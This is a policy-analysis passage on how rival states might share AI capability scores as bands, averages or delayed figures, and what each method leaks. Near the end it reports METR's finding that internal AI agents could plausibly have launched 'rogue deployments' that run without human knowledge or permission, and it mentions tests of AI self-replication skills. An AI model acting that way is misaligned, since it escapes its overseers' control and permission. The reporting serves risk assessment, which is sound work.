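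When capabilities can change, a close race may be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the risk is lower with a gap than in a close race, as in the model with fixed capabilities. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a dangerous version of the technology, and the risk falls when it catches up. A declaration that revealed a moderate gap between bitter rivals could then do more harm than one that showed they were level.

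Over time, rivals can also respond to each other's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is high enough, one stable outcome is for equally capable firms to both pause until safety research catches up. Each can hold back because it would see the other start racing and could respond.

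If a firm can hide its internal progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. In this model, openness helps close rivals, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model it endangers them when the race is very decisive. The difference is that rivals in this model are deciding whether to keep up a mutual pause, while those in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose once how many corners to cut. The paper is about firms, but it suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

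A third state complicates the question. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a state with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to attack first if it is growing stronger. Whether the state does best to stay ambiguous about its strength depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is. An AI score could present the same dilemma if it leaked beyond the rival it was meant for, since a score low enough to reassure one government might lead another to attack.

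## What does declaring a range hide, and what does it reveal?

A state that declares "160 to 170" hides where its score lies within a range that covers about eight months of progress. A rival can often recover part of what the range hides, depending on where its edges are, how often the state reports and what the rival already knows. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states report some quantities as ranges, but how a rival would use a range of AI scores has to be worked out by inference and arithmetic.

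### Drawing the bands

The two governments would have to fix the edges of the ranges in advance. If a state drew a new range around each score, it would probably put the score in the middle, and "158 to 168" would then reveal a score of 163.

Round numbers make convenient edges for a range, and on the ECI some of them also match the scores of released models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An official can therefore understand an edge at 150 as "as capable as GPT-5" without knowing how Epoch calculates the index.

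Bands of equal size suit the ECI, because the best score has lately grown by a roughly constant number of points each year, but not the time horizon, which doubles at fairly regular intervals. A band from zero to four hours would hold both GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, at 214 minutes, so a state could have spent over two years advancing from one to the other without its declaration changing. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the state would then pass through the band from 12 to 16 hours in about seven weeks, and the one from 28 to 32 hours in just over three. Bands whose upper limit is twice the lower, such as 2 to 4 hours, 4 to 8 hours and 8 to 16 hours, work better for the time horizon, because a state would spend about four months in each.

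The top band has to be open-ended, for example "16 hours or more", because METR doesn't trust its measurements beyond that point. An open-ended band hides the most from a rival, but it also makes the declaration useless as a warning, since models with time horizons of 20 hours and 20 weeks would get the same label. A leading state that used this scale would start in the top band, where Claude Mythos Preview already belongs, and stay there until the two sides agreed on harder tests.

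### How narrow or wide can a useful band be?

A band hides little if it is narrower than the error in the score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A rival given the exact figure still wouldn't know whether the model can manage tasks of about three hours or about twelve. Declaring "300 to 340 minutes" instead would hide almost nothing more. The interval reaches into three of the doubling bands. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the model's interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and METR (2026) insisted that readers take those error bars literally.

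Errors on the ECI are easier to live with. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, so between six and seven points wide. A band adds its own uncertainty to this. If the score is equally likely to lie anywhere in the band, and the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the total is:

√(s² + w²/12)

Claude Fable 5's score has a standard error of about 1.95 points. Reporting the score as a band two points wide would leave a rival only 4% more uncertain about the model's capability than reporting the exact score would. A five-point band would leave the rival 24% more uncertain, and a ten-point band 78%.

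The error itself has grown. For o1, from December 2024, Epoch AI's interval is less than three points wide. Part of the increase may simply reflect distance from GPT-5, whose score has no error because Epoch fixes it. Another reason is that the best models are outgrowing the tests. Epoch AI calculates the result it expects from a model on a benchmark as:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

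C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Once C is far above D, the result stays close to 100% however much the model improves. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. A result of 50% on the private problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a result of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Two states that agree on a range width today might later have to widen it or find harder tests.

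A band can also hide or exaggerate the effect of a change in method. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, but GPT-5 would have stayed in the band from 2 to 4 hours. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 rose by only 29%, from 94 to 121 minutes, but o3 would have moved up into that band because its new estimate was one minute over the 2-hour boundary.

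METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a starker example. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. METR considers both methods reasonable, but their results fall on opposite sides of a band edge at 8 hours. Epoch's revisions of the ECI are smaller but can also move a score across an edge. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.06 in a later table, and a revision that large would move a state at 160.5 down a band.

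The governments would therefore have to agree on the tasks and the analysis before discussing where the ranges should begin and end. They would also need similar standards for how hard testers try to draw out a model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that tests can badly misjudge a model without that effort. The network is a group of governments that includes the United States but not China.

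The published error may not be the right lower limit on a range's width, because a narrower range could still hide which state is ahead. METR thinks the biggest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the set. If two states use the same tasks, a set that inflates one model's score may inflate the other's too. Exact scores would then show who was ahead more reliably than the intervals suggest. It's unclear how far this holds, because the choice of tasks doesn't affect all models alike. Removing the public tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, but changed most other models' estimates by only 5 to 10%.

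A band can also be so wide that the rival learns nothing from it. Epoch AI's trend line gave a 90% chance that a record-setting model released on 3 September 2026 would score between 162 and 171. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167. A rival that knew a state was at the frontier would have learned almost nothing from "160 to 170". When a state's best model is public, a useful band has to be wider than the error of six or seven points but narrower than the public forecast of about nine, which leaves little room. The rival can learn more from a band for an unreleased model, because it may not know that the model exists, let alone whether it follows the trend.

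### What a move to the next band gives away

Suppose a state reports every three months and its score rises steadily by 15 points a year, or 3.75 points a quarter. It declared "150 to 160" last time and declares "160 to 170" now. The score must have passed 160 within the last three months, so a rival that assumes steady growth can infer that it is now between 160 and 163.75. The rival can then add 3.75 points each quarter, and its estimate stays just as precise.

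The timing of the next move up narrows the estimate. If it comes after two quarters, the score at the first move was between 162.5 and 163.75, and if it comes after three, the score was between 160 and 162.5.

Reporting less often does surprisingly little to hide a state's score. If the score was between 150 and 160 a year ago and is expected to have risen by 15 points, it should now be between 165 and 175. The rival can then halve whichever range the state declares. "160 to 170" narrows to 165 to 170, and "170 to 180" narrows to 170 to 175.

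Real scores don't rise steadily, because companies release models at irregular intervals and some are much bigger improvements than others. To check how much this matters, the table below applies ten-point bands and quarterly reports to two series of released models from Epoch AI's table, the best in the world and the best from China, from September 2024 to June 2026. It lists every quarter in which the best model moved up a band.

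| Quarter ending | Series | Previous best | New best | Points above the edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | World | o1-mini, 136.6 | o1, 142.7 | 2.7 |
| December 2024 | China | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.1 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 3.1 |
| June 2025 | China | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025), 142.0 | 2.0 |
| September 2025 | World | o3-pro, 147.5 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 0.0 |
| June 2026 | World | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 2.5 |
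| June 2026 | China | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 149.4 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 3.6 |

A rival that assumed steady growth would have been right all six times, since every new score was within 3.75 points of the edge. This was partly luck, because the world's best score rose by as little as 2.0 points in one quarter and as much as 6.0 in another, and China's by between 1.5 and 6.6. A state at 159 that gained 6 points would land at 165, well outside the rival's estimate. A careful rival would therefore allow for six or seven points above the edge, and would still know more than the band was meant to reveal. The estimate would be less reliable for a single company or a military programme, which might go a year without a new model and then improve by ten points at once.

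Changing the edges for every report can make this leak worse. Suppose a state's score stays at 158, and it declares "150 to 160", then "153 to 163", then "157 to 167". The three bands overlap only between 157 and 160, so the rival knows the score is in that range. Random edges have the same weakness. If ten-point bands are placed at random around an unchanged score, their overlap after four reports is four points wide on average. A rising score is harder to pin down this way, but only to the extent that the rival can't predict the rise.

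Setting the band edges at random once and then keeping them fixed would stop the two sides from haggling over which edges favor which side, but a move between bands would still reveal the score.

Overlapping bands would hide more of the score when a state switches bands. Suppose the bands run from 150 to 165 and from 160 to 175, and a state may use either while its score is between 160 and 165. If it secretly picks a switching point in the overlap, a rival that sees the switch can conclude only that the score is between 160 and 168.75. The uncertainty is almost nine points instead of less than four, and every declaration is still true. The drawback is that the bands are 50% wider, so the rival learns less from a report in which nothing has changed.

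### When close rivals land in different bands

Suppose two states score 158 and 162, a gap of four points, or about three months of progress. If the ranges start and end at multiples of ten, one state declares "150 to 160" and the other "160 to 170". Two states at 152 and 156 are also four points apart, but both declare "150 to 160".

If the position of the edges is random, and the gap between the states is smaller than the width of a band, the chance that an edge falls between them is:

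P(different bands) = gap / width

If two states' scores are 4 points apart and the bands are 10 points wide, the states fall in different bands 40% of the time. Wider bands separate close rivals less often, but the resulting error is larger when they do. Suppose the stronger state uses the middle of the other's band as its best guess. It will estimate the gap at 7 points on average when the two are in different bands, and at 2 points when they share one. These errors cancel out over many random positions of the scores relative to the band edges, but two governments compare their declarations in only one position at a time.

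The choice of edges would have mattered in July 2026. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was then Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 157.3, and the best model overall was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Edges at 150, 160 and 170 would have put China one band behind the United States, while edges at 155 and 165 would have put both countries in the same band. The two models' 90% intervals overlap slightly, so the scores alone don't show which grouping is fairer. Each government would have an obvious reason to prefer one set of edges.

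A declared range could persuade a state that it is further behind than it really is. This isn't always harmful, since rivals in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues cut fewer corners when they think the gap is large. But players who fell behind in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to take more risks.

### Planning for the top of the band

So far the rival has taken the middle of the band as its best guess. Defence planners may instead prepare for the worst case and read "150 to 160" as 160. The lower a state's true score is within the band, the more they would then overestimate the threat it poses. They would overestimate a state at 159 by only one point, but a state at 151 by nine, or about seven months of progress.

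Declaring a range can lead both states to conclude that they are losing, if each assumes the other is at the top of its range. Suppose two states at 151 and 152 both declare "150 to 160". Each plans as though the other were at 160, so the state at 151 believes it may be nine points behind, and the state at 152 believes it may be eight behind. With exact scores, both would have known that they were practically level. An open top band is worse, because it gives a cautious planner no upper limit to plan for.

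AI developers read capability levels cautiously even for their own models. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level on its scale. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the results behind this, with GPT-5 scoring 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scoring 76% in November. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September after further tests. It could run any test it liked on Astra, yet it spent more than three weeks treating it as a possible Critical model. A rival government that had only a range to go on, and couldn't order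 more tests, would presumably be at least as cautious.

A state near the bottom of its range could keep a rival from overestimating it by volunteering its exact score, although the rival may find a range easier to believe than an exact figure. If states near the bottom of their ranges did this regularly, reporting only "150 to 160" would start to suggest a score in the upper half.

### The levels AI developers already use

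The capability levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the closest existing thing to declared bands. The framework tracks a few fields in which AI could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. It defines a model as High in a field if the model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

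In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra as the company's first model at this level.

These levels classify danger and are of little use for ranking models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice across the industry, explains that companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta use similar frameworks. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon, and checks whether the model has it. Two models can both lack the capability even if they are years apart in everything else. The score on OpenAI's hacking exercise nearly tripled in three months while the company was still preparing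 for the High level in cybersecurity. A declaration of "below High" would have hidden that entire rise.

A state that declares "no model above High in cybersecurity" addresses a specific fear without revealing how it compares overall, which may be an advantage when two governments are reporting to each other. But the declaration also discloses a strength or weakness in a particular field, which an overall score would leave out.

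The edges are also much vaguer than "160". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. OpenAI's levels may also change, because the company is rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026). A rival that saw a state's model drop from Critical to High would need to know whether the model or the definition had changed.

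OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that come closer to bands on a capability scale. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own models' results, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. Two governments that set their bands on this measure couldn't be sure that the same score reflected the same capability in both countries' models.

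## What does an average across models hide, and what does it reveal?

Reporting an average avoids the argument over where bands should begin and end, because it combines several scores into one exact figure. How well that figure hides the individual scores depends on whether a government averages across the two states, the fields tested, its companies or its models.

An average of two states' scores hides nothing from either of them. A rival at 155 that learns the two states average 159 can double the average, subtract its own score and get 163. Statistical offices face the same problem with business surveys. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on protecting confidential statistics, gives the example of two mining companies that are alone in their region. If an office publishes their combined turnover, each company can subtract its own and learn the other's. A joint average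 would keep the two states' scores only from third countries. (National totals in arms treaties avoid this problem, because each side reports its own.)

An average over fields describes a single model, much as an overall ECI score does. It hides both weaknesses that a rival could exploit and dangerous strengths. Members of the international network of government testing institutes agree that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but they have not settled what information evaluators should share.

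An average across developers uses the score of each developer's best model and hides which developer is ahead. An average across models may include several from one developer. A state could give a rival either average, but the rival may be able to combine it with what it already knows to work out a hidden score.

### Subtracting the public scores

Suppose a state declares that its five best models average 160. Four of them are on the market, with public scores of 162, 158, 156 and 154. The rival can calculate the fifth:

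hidden score = number of models × average − sum of the known scores

The five scores add up to 800 and the public ones to 630, so the state has revealed that the unreleased model scores 170. Recovering a hidden figure in this way is called differencing.

Rounding the average to a whole number does little to hide the fifth model's score. A reported 160 then means anything from 159.5 to 160.5, which puts the total between 797.5 and 802.5 and the hidden score between 167.5 and 172.5. That five-point range is narrower than the measurement error of six or seven points in a recent ECI score. To hide the score as effectively as a ten-point band would, the state would have to round the average to the nearest even number.

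The scores of two hidden models are much harder to separate. If only the models scoring 162, 158 and 156 are public, the other two scores add up to 324. Both models might score 162, or one might score 170 and the other 154. The rival knows that the better one scores at least 162. If it is sure that neither scores below 150, it also knows that the better one can't score above 174.

A rival can also work out a new model's score by comparing reports from different dates, even if every model is secret. If four models average 157.5 in March, and the same four plus a new one average 160 in June, the new one scores 170. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British government statisticians, describes the same leak between tables. If one table covers people aged 15 to 19 and another covers those aged 15 to 18, subtracting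 the second from the first reveals the figures for 19-year-olds. A state could reduce this leak by adding new models only in pairs.

### Borrowing the rules of official statistics

The simplest protection is a minimum number of contributors. Statistical offices usually require three, because if there were only two, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own. The Government Analysis Function refers to a threshold of five for business surveys, which comes from a British law of 1947.

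A minimum number of contributors works poorly if most of the contributions are public. *Magnitude tabular data* considers a total for 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and must publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last one. The handbook treats this case as unusual and doubts that statistical offices should set their minimum high enough to cover it. With AI models it would be the normal case, so a sensible rule for declarations would count only the hidden scores. It should also count developers instead of models, since the handbook advises offices to merge all the contributions from one company before applying their rules.

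Dominance rules deal with totals that come mostly from one contributor. In the handbook's example, a total of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The second-largest contributor can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest is at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. The British guidance therefore treats a total as safe only if:

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.1 × x₁

T is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions. The other contributions must add up to at least 10% of x₁, so that any estimate of x₁ is imprecise.

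The five ECI scores pass this test because the three smallest add up to 468, and the rule requires only 17. But the rival can still calculate the hidden score because it knows the other four, and the rule is designed for an intruder who knows only one. The handbook also describes a stricter rule that accounts for an intruder's other knowledge. If the rival could estimate the sum of the three smallest scores to within 3%, or 14 points, the total would be unsafe under that rule, because 14 is less than the required 17.

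Time horizons are more likely to fail even the simpler test, because they grow by doubling. Five models with time horizons of 36 hours, 2 hours, 1 hour, 30 minutes and 30 minutes average 8 hours, but one model accounts for 36 of the 40 total hours. A rival that knew the other four were much older could guess that the best model's time horizon was somewhere below 40 hours. A geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) would be only 1.8 hours. That would hide the strongest model much better, but it would also badly mislead the rival about what the state can do.

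Statistical offices can also leave out a figure, which statisticians call suppression. They often have to leave out a second figure to protect the first. For example, if an office publishes a total of 56,600 and two of its three parts, 47,600 and 8,002, readers can work out that the third is 998. A state can't hide a released model's score this way, because outsiders can test the model themselves.

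The remaining method is to add random noise. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough, requires the published result to look almost the same whatever any single contributor's score was. This takes little noise with thousands of contributors, since each has little effect on the average, but a great deal with five. If scores can range from 140 to 180, changing one of five scores can move the average by up to 8 points. A common form of noise, at a moderate privacy setting, would then add an average error of 8 points, or about six months of progress.

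Publishing exact and altered figures together can also undo the protection. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the handbook, warns of this risk when offices publish exact averages but alter the counts behind them. For example, if all scores are whole numbers and the average is exactly 158⅓, the number of models must be a multiple of three, whatever number the state claims.

Few of these protections suit a country with only a handful of leading developers. Averaging could work if the figure included unreleased models from at least three developers, and if the state rounded it coarsely and never added one model at a time. A state with a single secret model would do better to report a range. It could instead report an average and keep the list of models secret, so that its rival wouldn't know which scores to subtract. But then the state could fill the average with old models, and the rival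 would have little reason to rely on the result.

### The strongest model gets lost

The danger from a state's AI depends mostly on its strongest model. If one model can break into a power grid, having four weaker ones doesn't make the state less dangerous. An average hides the strongest model's score, since an average of 160 could come from five models at 160, or from four at 150 and one at 200. A planner who prepares for the worst would have to consider both possibilities.

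The table below compares the average with three other figures the state could report for the same five models. The last column assumes that the rival knows the four public scores.

| Reported figure | Now | If the hidden model improves to 180 | If the state adds models at 140 and 142 | What the rival can now infer about the hidden model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 160 | 162 | 154.6 | It scores 170 |
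| Maximum | 170 | 180 | 170 | It scores 170 |
| Median (middle score) | 158 | 158 | 156 | It scores at least 158 |
| Number of models above 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | It scores above 165 |

In this example, the average serves both sides poorly. A rival that does the subtraction learns the hidden score, and one that doesn't sees a figure that understates the state's best model. The state can also lower the average by more than five points by including two weak models.

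The maximum matters most for risk, but it is the exact score of the best model. A state that wants to hide that score could declare a range for it instead. The median conceals the hidden model's score well, but it is useless as a warning because the best model could improve without limit while the median stayed at 158.

A count of the models above a threshold shows whether any has reached a worrying level, but not how far above it they are. Unlike the maximum, it also shows when a capability is spreading, such as when the count rises from one to four. An average is more useful for judging whether a country's developers are improving as a group, but not for judging whether one of them has a dangerous lead.

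### Pooled and anonymous results in practice

The UK government already publishes AI test results without naming the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of the institute's tests of more than 30 advanced systems. Its appendix states, "We do not label specific models or companies."

Many of its charts show the maximum, or best result so far, but the text also uses averages and counts. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

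Readers can see from this how fast the frontier is moving, and in which fields. They may also guess some of the models' names, because the charts place models by release date and release dates are public. Those guesses could mislead them, since UK AISI sometimes tested a later version of a model than the one first released. Readers can't reliably work out which company or country is ahead, and the institute didn't intend the results for that purpose.

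Before this report, UK AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings also inform its work with national security partners and international counterparts. These partners and counterparts presumably get more detail than the public does. A rival state would have only the public version and whatever its spies could find out.

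Government institutes also hide the names of models when they test together. In one cyber exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU tested two open-source models that UK AISI identifies only as E and F. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* also uses letters, but it describes Model A as larger with closed weights, B as larger with open weights and C as smaller with open weights, which narrows down which models they could be. Participation has been uneven even among these partners. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only three published exercises by the international network, the last in July 2025, without the United States.

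METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pools results from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report about the industry, and the companies had no right to veto the public one. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learn about a risk in the group without learning whose agents were the most capable.

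The companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information, or leave the project without announcing it publicly. If companies had the same right to leave a national average, the one with the strongest secret model might have the most reason to leave. The average would then fall even though no model had become weaker.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires anonymised summaries of safety incidents, not of capability scores. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, though the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The office must produce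 an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due to the state legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

These summaries could show what kinds of incidents developers are reporting, but they would be a poor guide to capability. A low number might mean weak models, good safeguards or incidents that nobody noticed. The summaries might also fail to keep companies anonymous, because the law sets no minimum number of incidents for a summary. If there were only one incident in a year and newspapers had covered it, readers could easily identify the company.

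Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to submit them confidentially. A rival government would probably learn more from these risk summaries than from the incident summaries, since the risk summaries may concern models that no outsider has tested. The law doesn't require the annual report to include the risk summaries, even in anonymous form.

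## What does late release hide, and what does it reveal?

A state that reports its best model's score a year late still gives its rival an exact figure. The delay hides only what has changed since the measurement. States already exchange year-old figures about some conventional weapons, but AI capabilities change much more in a year than tank fleets do.

### How far behind is a late score?

The table shows how much capability a state that keeps pace with the frontier would gain during a given lag, if ECI scores rise by 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months.

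| Lag | Points missing from the declared ECI score | Declared time horizon as a share of the current one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 59% |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 35% |
| 12 months | 15 | 12.5% (an eighth) |
| 24 months | 30 | 1.6% (a sixty-fourth) |

How far a delayed score falls behind the current one depends on the kind of task. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found the time horizon for hacking has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a year-old figure would be a little under a quarter of the current one.

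### Projecting an old score forwards

The rival can do the same conversion and add back what the lag removed:

current ECI score ≈ declared score + yearly growth × lag in years

current time horizon ≈ declared time horizon × 2^(lag / doubling time)

The next table tests the first formula on the world's best ECI scores, from Epoch AI. It adds 15 points to the best score from a year earlier and compares the result with the actual best score.

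| Date | Best score a year earlier | Projected score | Actual best score | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of September 2025 | 136.6 | 151.6 | 150.0 | 2 too high |
| End of December 2025 | 142.7 | 157.7 | 155.1 | 3 too high |
| End of March 2026 | 144.6 | 159.6 | 158.6 | 1 too high |
| End of June 2026 | 147.5 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| 3 September 2026 | 150.0 | 165.0 | 167 | 2 too low |

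A rival that treated the year-old scores as current would have been off by 12 to 17 points. With the projection, it would have been off by at most three, which is about the measurement error in a recent score. The first two rows make the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch estimated the 15-point rate from data up to December 2025. The other three are fair forecasts, but they describe the best model from any company, and a single secret programme would probably progress less evenly.

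The projection fails when the trend changes. The best score at the end of 2023 was 126.2, and progress until then had been about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A rival projecting from that trend would have expected about 134 at the end of 2024, but the actual best score was 142.7, from OpenAI's o1. The error of 8.5 points equals nearly seven months of progress, even at the faster rate.

o1 was an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted later ones, up to a year ahead. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress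 two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A state that had developed reasoning models in secret, and declared its scores a year late, would have hidden the most important change of that period.

Time horizons are harder to project, because the effect of a small disagreement about the doubling time grows with the lag. Suppose a state declares a year-old time horizon of two hours. The current figure is 16 hours if the doubling time is four months, and 34 hours if it is 89 days, METR's estimate from January 2026.

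Regular late reports also show the rival how fast the state has been improving, more precisely than bands would. The rival can still use them to check what its spies have told it, but a year later than with prompt declarations.

### What the trend would have missed

Late release mainly hides departures from the trend, which are exactly what a rival wants to know about if it fears a secret jump. It also hides slowdowns. With a one-year lag, a state that paused development six months ago would keep declaring scores from before the pause for another six months.

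The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a short lag can hide. It tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, reported that the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, on the setup that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

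With a six-month lag, a state with the best model would still have been declaring 0.50% at the end of September and would not have released the 62.7% score until March 2027. Projection would not have helped, because the benchmark was new and had no trend to extend. Even a one-month lag would have hidden a lot, since the best score ARC Prize had reported by early August was 30.16%, from Claude Opus 5.

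ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but on the ECI it was only two points above the projection. Similarly, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. But the best ECI score that month, 161.7 from GPT-5.5 Pro, was slightly below the 162.1 given by the projection from a year earlier.

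A rival that received late ECI scores could estimate the current overall score quite well without knowing that the other side's models had become much better at hacking. If it received late scores for each field instead, the current scores would be harder to estimate, because single benchmarks move less regularly than the ECI.

### Lag and the distance between competitors

How much delaying results protects the leader depends on how quickly others catch up. The best-studied gap is between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

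At 15 points a year, though, 8 points take more than six months. The two figures differ because Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse than an earlier leader. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models.

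UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks that test specific skills, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it got only as far as a model from November 2025. UK AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match April's jumps in capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates a later estimate of six to seven months to October 2026.

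Suppose a state measures a score of 167 in September 2026 and declares it a year later. If the trend and the 8-point gap both hold, open-weight models will have reached 167 by about the middle of March 2027, and 174 by the time of the declaration. The rival would learn of a capability that anyone could have downloaded for six months. With a three-month lag, open-weight models would be at about 163, so the rival would still learn that four more points were possible.

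Delaying a score for longer than the leader's lead protects the leader, because a rival gains little from learning that a capability is possible after it has been publicly achieved. For the same reason, the delayed score reveals little about present dangers.

The gap between two states may differ from the gap between open and closed models, although the two gaps were similar in July 2026. China's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, reached a level that an American model had first passed on 5 March. But the gap can be much wider in a single field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

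Governments already measure each other's released models without waiting for a declaration. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has tracked the overall capabilities of the best American and Chinese models over time. But even an old score can be alarming if the state never released the model. Suppose a state reveals in September 2027 that it had a secret model that scored 175 a year earlier, when the best public model scored 167. The rival learns that the state once had a hidden lead of eight points, and may assume that it still does.

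### When should a contest organiser announce progress?

Economists have studied delay in innovation contests, where an organiser offers a prize and decides when to tell competitors about each other's progress. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two equally skilled competitors who need two breakthroughs in sequence to win. At the start, nobody knows whether the first breakthrough is possible. Each competitor spends resources on its effort and sees only its own progress unless the organiser announces the other's.

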